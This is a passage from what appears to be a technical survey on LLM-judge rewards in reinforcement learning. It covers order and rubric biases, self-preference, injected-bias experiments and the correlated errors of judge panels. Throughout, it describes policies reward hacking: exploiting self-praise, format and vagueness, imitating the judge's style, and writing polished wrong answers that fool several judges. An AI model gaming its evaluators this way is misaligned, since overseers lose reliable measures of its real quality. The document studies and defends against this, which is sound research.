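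Rubrics also reduce order bias, but much less reliably. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested judges that compare images and found gaps of 30.2 to 34.6 points between the two orders without rubrics. Rubrics that the judge's model wrote without examples left gaps of 27.8 to 31.6 points, while rubrics built with guidance from human preferences reduced them to between 8.9 and 10.3.

### When the answers are close

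The size of the order effect depends on what the judge is comparing. Pan and colleagues report that it is strongest when two answers are of similar quality. In *AesRM* (2026), a study of judges for generated video, swapping the two videos reversed the preference of one judge, UniRM, on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another. In training, the judge often compares answers of similar quality, because all rollouts for a prompt come from the same policy. Order effects may therefore be larger in training than on a benchmark where one answer is clearly better.

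This case is hard to classify because the policy influences how close its answer is to the opponent's, and so how much the order matters. The derivation above still holds, and no answer gains from its position. But even with swapping, a losing answer can gain by being hard to compare, for instance by being vague where a clear statement would expose a mistake. In the last two rows of the table, a rollout that is worse by 2 gets a reward of 0.12 from a judge with no order effect, but 0.37 if it makes the comparison so hard that the order effect rises to 3.

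The gain is limited because an answer that the judge rates lower can't get a swapped average above 0.5, however large the order effect becomes, as long as that effect simply adds to the other influences. A larger order effect also pulls a better answer's average down towards 0.5, which lowers its reward. A policy could therefore learn to raise the reward of bad answers this way, but not to win with them. This follows from the formula, but only a training experiment would show whether policies actually do it.

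Discarding the pairs on which the judge picks a different winner when their order is reversed avoids the problem but creates another one, because among equally good answers it keeps the pairs that style decides. Xu, Liu and colleagues filtered pairs this way when they trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of rewards. For example, if two equally good answers look alike and the judge's order effect is 1, the verdict follows the order and the filter drops the pair. If one answer has formatting worth 1.5, it wins in both orders and the filter keeps the pair.

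### One random order or two calls

A developer can also show the judge each pair only once, in a random order. The expected reward is exactly the average over both orders, so this is as durable as asking twice and needs one fewer call per pair, but the reward is noisier. With an order effect of 1, a rollout that equals its opponent gets 0.73 or 0.27 depending on the order, a bigger difference than the stylistic feature in the table made.

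GRPO can magnify this noise. If eight rollouts are equally good, but the judge reads four of them before the opponent and four after it, the rewards are 0.73 and 0.27. Normalization turns these into advantages of +0.94 and −0.94, as large as if four answers had been right and four wrong. The resulting update is noise, so it doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction, and experiments with random errors by Plesner and colleagues suggest that training can tolerate a good deal of it.

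A developer can easily avoid most of this problem by drawing the order once per group instead of once per rollout. If all eight rollouts come first, all get 0.73 and the advantages are zero, as they should be. Order effects that differ between rollouts remain, but they average out over many groups if the order keeps changing. Always putting the rollout first also cancels the shared effect within a group, but the remaining effects no longer average out, and with yes-or-no verdicts every rollout that trails by less than the order bonus counts as a win.

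How much order bias matters depends on the judge. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked the answers of five models 15,000 times. Depending on the position in which an answer was shown, it was ranked first 17.9% to 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% if there were no order bias. The researchers then randomized the order for each call, and a second call would add little for an effect this small. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* also trained its image models with one call per comparison. The two images were fresh samples from the policy, so neither was systematically more likely to appear first. In that setup, the remaining gap of about nine points mostly adds noise.

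### A fixed opponent

Pairwise training compares each rollout with another answer. Xu, Zuo and colleagues chose one comparison answer per prompt before training, by sampling several answers from the starting model and keeping the one that a separate reward model scored highest. Xu, Liu and colleagues used the current policy's most likely answer, so the comparison answer changed during training.

The evaluator picks the opponent, but no choice of opponent can neutralize a style bias, at least as long as influences add up in log-odds. The opponent's headings lower the log-odds of every rollout in the group by the same amount, so a rollout with headings still scores above an equally good one without them. The choice of opponent changes the gaps between rewards but not the ranking of the rollouts.

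Xu, Zuo and colleagues argue that a large lead over the opponent protects against reward hacking, because the chance of winning is then close to 1 and further tricks add little. A feature that adds 1 to a rollout's score raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73 when the rollout and its opponent are otherwise equal, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 when the rollout already leads by 3. They trained with PPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and there the argument makes sense. GRPO does divide by it, which removes much of the protection. If half of a group has the feature and the rollouts are otherwise equal, the advantages are +0.94 and −0.94 whether the group starts level with the opponent or 3 ahead.

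Their policy scored 52.3 on an internal test suite, against 50.9 for one trained with ordinary PPO on a single-answer reward model. They attribute the improvement in reasoning to less reward hacking. But they changed the reward model, the opponent and the order averaging together, and didn't report the gap between reward and true quality, so we can't tell from this result how much the order averaging contributed.

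The quality of the opponent also mattered, but choosing it from more samples did not always help. In experiments with a smaller policy, the final score was 39.2 with a single random sample as the opponent, 41.7 with the best of 30 and 41.2 with the best of 50. Xu, Zuo and colleagues suspect that the reward model's top choice was no longer trustworthy with more than 30 samples. If so, the opponent was also the result of optimizing against a flawed judge.

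### The order of criteria and scores

Scoring one answer at a time avoids bias from the order of answers, but not other order effects. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges with rubrics in many orders. One experiment changed the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores from 1 to 5. If order made no difference, the judges would choose the score in each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite preference.

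In another experiment, the judges scored several criteria in one prompt, and the order of the criteria varied. The position of a criterion affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. The largest difference in score between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

These shifts change which answer wins. On three datasets with four candidate answers per prompt, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues compared rankings from the usual fixed order with rankings averaged over balanced orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. On two of the datasets the judges gave only one overall score, so the changes there must come from the order of the scores rather than the order of the criteria. Some of the changes may come from ties, which are common when a nearly deterministic judge gives whole-number scores. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the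 judge with the least order bias on average, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

That last result matters most for training. When the average bias is near zero, the order of the criteria doesn't shift scores overall, but it can still raise the scores of some answers and lower others. If the order is fixed, the policy can exploit these differences. Suppose a judge should weigh accuracy and warmth equally but gives 60% of the weight to whichever criterion comes first. If accuracy always comes first, the policy can increase its reward by sacrificing warmth for accuracy. If the order alternates, each criterion gets half the weight on average and the incentive disappears. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues didn't train a policy, so the size of this effect in training is unknown.

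Asking the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the order effect by about a third. Averaging over different orders did more, and random orders worked about as well as a balanced set. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, while averaging ten repetitions of the same order gave 8%. Repetition removes only the randomness in the judge's output, because the order effect is the same each time. In GRPO, all rollouts in a group should again share the order, so that any shift they have in common cancels.

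### A judge's preference for its own family

Self-preference seems to be outside the policy's control, because the developer chooses the judge and a policy can't change its own model family. If the judge added a fixed bonus to every answer from its own family, the bonus would cancel out in GRPO, because all rollouts in a group come from the same policy.

But a judge sees only the text, not the author's name. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wataoka and colleagues that explains self-preference by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Judges tend to prefer text that is predictable to them, and text from their own model family usually is. Perplexity varies between rollouts, so a policy can raise its reward by writing more like the judge. If this explanation is right, self-preference is a bias the policy can control, and a policy from a different family could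 learn to exploit it too. Order swapping doesn't remove this bias, because the text is equally predictable in either position.

### Injecting a known bias

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to say which bias a policy exploited, because the biases are mixed together and true quality is unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they add one known bias to the reward:

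reward = clean score + α × bonus

The clean score comes from an LLM judge with a rubric. A second judge checks whether the answer has a certain feature, and the bonus is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α was 0.5, half of the clean score's range. The bonus depends only on the answer, so changing the order could not remove it.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two prompt sets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health questions. Each run rewarded one of four features: particular words, a tone of polite good wishes, praise for the answer itself, or a rigid format. They defined the start of hacking as the point when the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They calculated the starting step under 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

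The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
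| HealthBench | Format | never | not reported |
| VerInstruct | Tone | never | not reported |

Wang, Hao and colleagues distinguish discoverability, how soon a policy finds a bias, from exploitability, how fast it then exploits the bias. They explain discoverability by the odds ratio in the last column, which divides the odds that a good answer has the feature by the odds that a poor one does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. At 0.53, the odds are about half as high for good answers, so training for quality also discourages the feature. The policy found the two self-praise biases, which have the lowest ratios, more than 150 steps after all the others.

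The pattern is plausible but rests on six runs, and the odds ratio can't fully explain whether or when hacking begins. Word choice on HealthBench and format on VerInstruct had similar ratios, 0.91 and 0.86, yet hacking began at steps 91 and 301. The odds ratio also leaves out how often the policy writes the feature, which Lyu and colleagues found to be half of what determines exposure. Wang, Hao and colleagues themselves suggest that two biases were never exploited because the features were rare.

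How exploitable a bias was depended on how easily the policy could produce the favored feature. In five of the six runs, all but the one with the format bias, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the words every time, the tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time.

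Making the bias smaller didn't prevent hacking. On HealthBench, the policy began to exploit the word bias at step 70 when α was 1.0, at step 91 when it was 0.5 and at step 133 when it was 0.3. For the format bias on VerInstruct, the steps were 262, 301 and 316. The format then took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the value of α. A grading-time correction that cut a bias by 70% would look excellent on a fixed test set, but here an equal cut delayed hacking by 63 steps on HealthBench and 54 on VerInstruct.

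The biases that the policy found last did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on the clean score raised this to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Training with the word and tone biases gave 44.4 and 43.2. A short test run would have missed the self-praise bias, and a general benchmark might have missed it too. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge is biased toward some of the same features.

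The clean score comes from an LLM judge with its own biases, so it is an imperfect gold check. In a small sample, it differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. The injected biases are also cruder than natural ones, because the bonus is large and the second judge checks only for the feature. The policy may take longer to find natural biases, or it may exploit several at once.

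A developer doesn't have the clean score during an ordinary run but can still detect this kind of hacking from the training logs. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave an LLM agent the prompts, answers, rewards and rubrics, without telling it which bias they had added. The better version of the agent compared answers from early and late in training, and it located the onset of hacking in all six runs with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined one training step at a time raised no alarm in three of those runs. A single self-praising answer can look harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when the same closing line appears in many answers.

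## Panels of judges and the errors that averaging leaves

Order swapping works because the order has nothing to do with the answer. Many judge errors do depend on the answer, and a panel is the correction that developers use against those. The case for it has four steps:

1. Every judge makes mistakes.
2. Different judges make different mistakes.
3. Averaging the scores cancels the differences.
4. So an answer can't earn a high reward by fooling one judge.

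The first step is safe. The third is roughly right, although an answer that one judge in five overrates by 5 points still gains 1 point in a plain average. The second step is weak. Developers train judges on overlapping text and tune them towards similar preferences, so the judges can make the same mistake on the same answer. Averaging doesn't cancel a shared mistake, so an answer can win because all the judges overrate it for the same reason.

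### Shared and individual error

Judge *j*'s error on an answer has two parts:

*e*ⱼ = *c* + *u*ⱼ

Here *c* is the shared error, which is the same for every judge on the panel, and *u*ⱼ is the judge's individual error. Both vary from answer to answer. If the individual errors are independent and equally large, the average error of *J* judges has the variance

Var(*c*) + Var(*u*) / *J*

Adding judges shrinks the second term and leaves the first as it was. Let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which here equals the shared fraction of each judge's error variance. The panel's average is then as noisy as the average of this many independent judges:

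effective number = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.67 independent judges, and twenty are equivalent to 1.9. Adding more judges can't raise this effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

A larger panel also gives the policy less error to exploit, but most of what remains is shared by all the judges, so none of them would catch it. With ρ = 0.5, half of a single judge's error variance is shared. For the average of five judges the shared fraction is 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and for twenty it is 95%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then when the five-judge panel overrates an answer by 1 point, an average of 0.83 points comes from the shared error.

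### How many judges a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.46.

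Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on similar tasks and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt gave about 2.6 effective votes. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model, so five such votes are worth barely more than one.

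Stronger judges share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight judges with frontier models on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, although the three models come from different companies.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
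|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Models and prompts combined (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A panel with a higher effective number isn't necessarily more accurate. On the same 400 pairs, a majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, while a majority vote of the ten open-weight judges was right 60.3% of the time, with ties counted as wrong. The effective number measures how much a panel improves on its own members, and the open-weight judges were individually poor.

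### Why different families make the same mistakes

Two studies from 2025 had already found that models from different companies often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. This held across 130 models, even when they compared each model only with those of other developers, and they warned that it could undermine panels.

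Both studies also found that a judge's mistakes are linked to those of the model it grades, which matters more for training. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model 67%. A policy whose mistakes resemble the panel's therefore starts training already producing wrong answers that several judges accept. These answers have high exposure, in Lyu and colleagues' terms.

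Mixing model families in a panel helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most correlated pairs in that study were all pairs of judges from different families.

Mixing strong and weak judges lowers the correlation between their errors further. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges, which erred on about 11% of pairs, and open-weight judges, which erred on about 34%. With those figures, a weak judge is still wrong on roughly 43% of a strong judge's mistakes, so it is only a little better than a coin flip on those pairs.

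Selecting judges carefully seems more promising. Li and colleagues started from panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate but duplicated other members. A developer would need labelled answers to find such swaps.

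Average correlation also doesn't show how many wrong answers a panel accepts, and training can exploit those answers. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of wrong answers, and any two of them both accept 4%. The correlation is 0.33 and the effective number of judges is 1.8. If the three overlaps consist of the same answers, all three judges accept 4% of wrong answers, and so does a majority vote. If the overlaps are separate, a unanimous vote accepts no wrong answers, but a majority vote accepts 12%. The right way to combine the votes depends on which case holds, and the effective number can't distinguish them.

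*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures it on 67 models solving maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The result rests on 17 problems, and the models were answering questions rather than judging answers. Still, it suggests that the effective number understates how often a whole panel fails at once, and a policy needs only a few such failures to start exploiting them.

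### How searching amplifies the shared error

All these measurements use fixed answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ask what happens when someone searches for answers that the panel rates highly. Their main case is best-of-N. Leaving aside any offset that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the expected amount by which the panel overrates the chosen answer is at most

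√(2*v* log *N*)

where *v* is the variance of the panel's average error and log is the natural logarithm. The result requires that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the *N* answers, is at most twice as large.

The table gives the bound when each judge's error has a variance of 1.

| Panel | *v* | *N* = 8 | *N* = 64 | *N* = 1,000 |
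|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.0 | 2.04 | 2.88 | 3.72 |
| Five judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.58 | 2.23 | 2.88 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 2.04 | 2.63 |
| Five judges, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 1.66 |

In best-of-*N*, the bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, as the square root of log *N*. But when ρ = 0.5, an unlimited panel choosing among 64 candidates has the same bound as a single judge choosing among 8. Five independent judges would do better than any number of judges with that correlation.

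The bound doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the panel's error on each new answer averages zero given the search's results so far. Training breaks this condition when it makes overrated answers more common, because the average error then rises as training continues.

They also tested panels on real models, using reward models as the judges. In the first audit, a small generator wrote 32 answers per prompt and the panel picked one. Four judges from three families had an effective number of about 1.5. Compared with a single judge, they reduced the overrating of the chosen answer from 1.19 to 0.80 with one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another, on a standardized scale. The panel's choices improved much less, with the quality lost relative to the best candidate falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from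 1.72 to 1.45. A held-out reward model measured quality. The panel was compared with only one judge, so part of the difference may come from which judges were on the panel.

The second audit fixed both problems. It used grade-school maths questions with exact answers and tried all 31 panels that five judges can form. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, a small gain with a 95% interval (0.3 to 5.8) that excludes zero.

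### Agreement can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the amount of disagreement within a panel can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five judges may have overrated it by 3 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so nothing computed from them can tell the cases apart.

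Disagreement among judges reflects only the errors they don't share. For five judges with an error variance of 1 each and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the expected disagreement (the variance of their scores around the panel's average) is 0.8 × (1 − ρ). As ρ rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9, disagreement falls from 0.80 to 0.40 to 0.08, which makes the panel look more reliable. But the variance of the panel's average error rises from 0.20 to 0.60 to 0.92, which leaves more error for a policy to exploit.

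A developer therefore needs a gold check from outside the panel, and a noisy one can mislead in either direction. If the gold check rates an answer 1 point too low, every judge seems to overrate it by 1 point, which looks the same as a shared error. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the panel's average error was 0.625, but gold-check noise with a variance of 0.5 raised the estimate to 1.12. Two gold checks with independent errors solve the problem. The developer measures the panel's error on each answer against both checks, multiplies the two measurements, and averages the products across answers, which cancels the noise. In the simulation, this brought the estimate back to 0.62.

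The opposite mistake, missing an error that the panel's judges share, is more dangerous for training. If the gold check is another LLM judge with the same error, comparing the panel against it hides the error.

Panels are most useful on tasks where good gold checks are hardest to get. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families as gold checks. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they tended to rank answers to the open-ended prompts in opposite orders. Even when exact maths answers served as one of the two gold checks, 80 pairs of answers were far too few for a useful guarantee about the panel's errors. Afrin and Shihab estimate that about 100,000 pairs would be needed.

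### Mean, majority, worst case and penalty

A developer can combine the scores in several ways. The mean gives every judge equal weight. A majority vote ignores how far the outvoted judges' scores are from the majority's. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, so one judge can keep the reward low. An uncertainty penalty lowers the mean by a multiple of the variance between the judges' scores.

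In this invented example, five judges score three answers. A judge accepts an answer it scores 5 or higher, and the penalty is half the variance.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Majority | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools one judge | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 10 | 5.2 | reject | 4 | 2.3 |
| Good, with one harsh judge | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 5.4 | accept | 3 | 4.7 |
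| Fools every judge | 4 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | accept | 7 | 7.0 |

The mean barely separates the first two answers, and the worst-case rule ranks them in the wrong order. The majority vote and the penalty handle them well. But every scoring rule ranks the third answer first, and the majority vote accepts it too.

Researchers had found the same limit with ensembles of reward models before panels of LLM judges became common. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They used the set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a larger reward model takes the place of people, but in some experiments they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With flipped labels, averaging the scores still led to overoptimization in best-of-N, while the worst-case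 rule and the disagreement penalty showed none even at 12,500 candidates. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Stopping it with a single reward model required a drift penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality.

The worst-case rule works as long as at least one judge isn't fooled. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found cases where every judge was fooled. They trained reward models, using human preferences for two of their three tasks, and varied the seed at different stages. Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, though the gain was modest. When the ensemble chose the best of several summaries, its choice beat the starting policy's summary 90% of the time with different pretraining seeds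 and 87.3% with only different fine-tuning seeds, compared with 85.3% for a single model.

Reinforcement learning against these ensembles still produced reward hacking. The share of answers in a list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. The ensemble members rewarded the same habits, so combining their scores differently would not have helped much. In other tests, Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules for combining scores, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

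The two studies may differ because their errors came from different sources. Randomly flipped labels can cause different errors in each reward model, whereas every model can learn the same slight human preference for longer summaries. LLM judges are probably closer to the second case because they have learned from much of the same human writing.

Later comparisons also found little difference between the rules. In the second audit by Afrin and Shihab, the mean picked a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 problems, and the worst-case rule and the penalty each did so on 10.8%, a difference of one problem. A correct answer was available on about 37% of the problems. Kohli weighted judges by accuracy and estimated their error rates, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

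Outside evidence can correct errors that reweighting the judges can't, but only if it has enough influence on the panel's decision. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one judge's vote on programming tasks with the result of a test suite. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on decisions with a one-vote margin and didn't change on any others, because a single vote can't overturn a wider margin, such as the one that results when all the judges share an error. A developer with a test suite should therefore let a failed test overrule the panel instead of counting it as one vote.

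## Wrong answers that convince every judge

During training, the policy may learn to exploit the quirks of the judge it trains against, which a second judge would catch. A panel is less useful if the policy instead learns to write wrong answers that look right to almost any reader.

Zhou's self-play experiment tests this most directly. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. In each of two rounds, a Qwen3 model graded four of its own answers to each of 128 problems from the GSM8K dataset, then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same problem. A control run used exact answer matching instead of the judge to choose the preferred answers. There, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not from DPO.

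The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter after training than before, and they were cleanly laid out with bad arithmetic. The policy hadn't learned a trick of style, so a correction for length or formatting would catch none of them. Wang's GRPO runs produced the same kind of answer. In one, a 1.5B policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a 7B judge accepted it. Wang examined 220 answers that had fooled the judges. The first mistake was a wrong plan in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28.

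### Whether other judges accept the same errors

Zhou then showed the policy's answers to judges that had not been used in training. All of them accepted more of its wrong answers than before training and were worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Acceptance of right answers minus acceptance of wrong ones, before → after (points) |
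|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 36.0 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, unanimous | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31.1 → 8.6 |

These figures come from the mildest of three training runs. Averaged over all three, the unanimous panel ended up accepting 65% of wrong answers. Even in the mildest run, the panel rejected hardly any wrong answers that the Llama judge alone would have accepted, so adding the other two judges barely helped.

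The Llama judge was the exception. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 9 points, while its acceptance of right answers, inferred from the table, fell from 75% to 65%. About half of its lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore came from rejecting right answers rather than accepting wrong ones.

Wang found much weaker transfer to a Llama judge. The fooled fraction is 0 if a judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did before training and 1 if it accepts all of them. Answers that policies had learned to write against a 1.5B Qwen judge fooled that judge almost completely, but they gave the Llama judge fooled fractions of only 0.05 and −0.18. Answers learned against the 3B and 7B Qwen judges gave higher fractions, from 0.07 to 0.36, though the 7B figures include some correct answers that the answer parser misread.

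One possible explanation is that fooling a stronger judge takes a more convincing answer, which then convinces other judges too. But arithmetic slips were no more common in the answers that fooled the weaker judges, so the kinds of mistake don't clearly support this explanation.

The fooled fraction also depends on the judge. When Wang trained the same 0.5B policy against judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fraction levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less.

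Score gains can also transfer to other judges when the model giving the answers doesn't change. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues trained one model to write instructions that raise another model's scores from a judge. The gains carried over to GPT and Claude judges, although accuracy was no better (44.2% with the instructions, 45.9% without).

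### Putting the panel into the reward

Zhou also trained the policy against the unanimous panel itself in three runs. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

The policy had thus learned errors that could convince judges outside the panel. However, the outside judge belongs to the same family as the policy and one panel member, so this result doesn't show whether the errors would convince an unrelated model. The panel was still somewhat better than one judge, since the policy's own judge ended up accepting 89% of wrong answers on the same problems.

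Replacing the judge helped about as much as adding two more. When a Llama judge alone supplied the reward for the Qwen policy, the pass rate exceeded accuracy by 0.40 after training, compared with 0.61 for self-judging on the same 128 test problems. This is an improvement, but a reward that overstates accuracy by 40 points is still useless.

### One signal behind every verdict

Zhou offers a proof that no sensible voting rule can escape this. It assumes that each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Call this plausibility *s*, and let *q*ᵢ(*s*) be the probability that judge *i* accepts a wrong answer with plausibility *s*. The proof needs two assumptions:

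1. Every *q*ᵢ rises with *s*, or at least never falls.
2. Once *s* is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent.

For a panel of three that must agree, it follows that

E[*q*₁(*s*) *q*₂(*s*) *q*₃(*s*)] ≥ E[*q*₁(*s*)] × E[*q*₂(*s*)] × E[*q*₃(*s*)]

where E is the average over wrong answers. The left side is the panel's false-positive rate, and the right side is what three unrelated judges would achieve. The panel can only equal that or do worse.

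The second part of the proof covers every monotone rule, meaning any rule under which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Majority voting and unanimity are both monotone. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, a panel using a monotone rule is too. A policy that makes its wrong answers more plausible therefore can't lower the false-positive rate of any monotone rule, and will usually raise the rate for all of them.

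Suppose three judges each accept 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 90% of polished ones, and that training raises the polished share of the policy's wrong answers from 50% to 90%.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 55% | 83% |
| Majority of three | 54% | 89% |
| All three must accept | 37% | 66% |

Three judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would unanimously accept only 17% of wrong answers at the start of training. Requiring unanimity is the best rule in the table, but it still gets much worse during training. When judges give scores, a penalty for disagreement isn't monotone, because one very high score can lower the total, but it can't catch an error that all the judges share.

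The argument is valid, and some of the evidence indicates that real judges fit its assumptions. On the trained policy's wrong answers, the verdicts of any two of the three judges had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.38, which makes the panel equivalent to fewer than two independent judges. All three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if they had erred independently. Of the 255 answers that convinced all three judges only after training, 117 had convinced none of them before. It's hard to see how training against one judge could move so many answers from no votes to three unless the judges respond to much the same thing.

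Correlated verdicts don't prove that judges respond to only one signal, though, because judges that share some cues and differ on others would also produce them. Wang's transfer test is a better check, because the two accounts predict different results. Training had driven the 1.5B Qwen judge to accept nearly every wrong answer. If plausibility were the only signal, it must have risen, and the Llama judge's acceptance shouldn't have fallen, but it did fall with the 1.5B policy. The figure has no error margin and the judges were small, but it suggests that the one-signal assumption is only roughly true.

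The proof also shows only that a panel's false-positive rate can't fall as answers become more plausible, not how high the rate must go. If one judge rejected 40% of even the most plausible wrong answers, a panel that required unanimity would accept at most 60% of them. The Llama judge seemed that resistant while the policy trained against Qwen alone. Once the Llama judge joined the panel that supplied the reward, the panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, so the Llama judge must have accepted at least as many. It had resisted earlier partly because nothing was being optimized against it.

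The proof doesn't cover a judge that commits to its own answer before it uses the policy's, which Zhou found far harder to fool.

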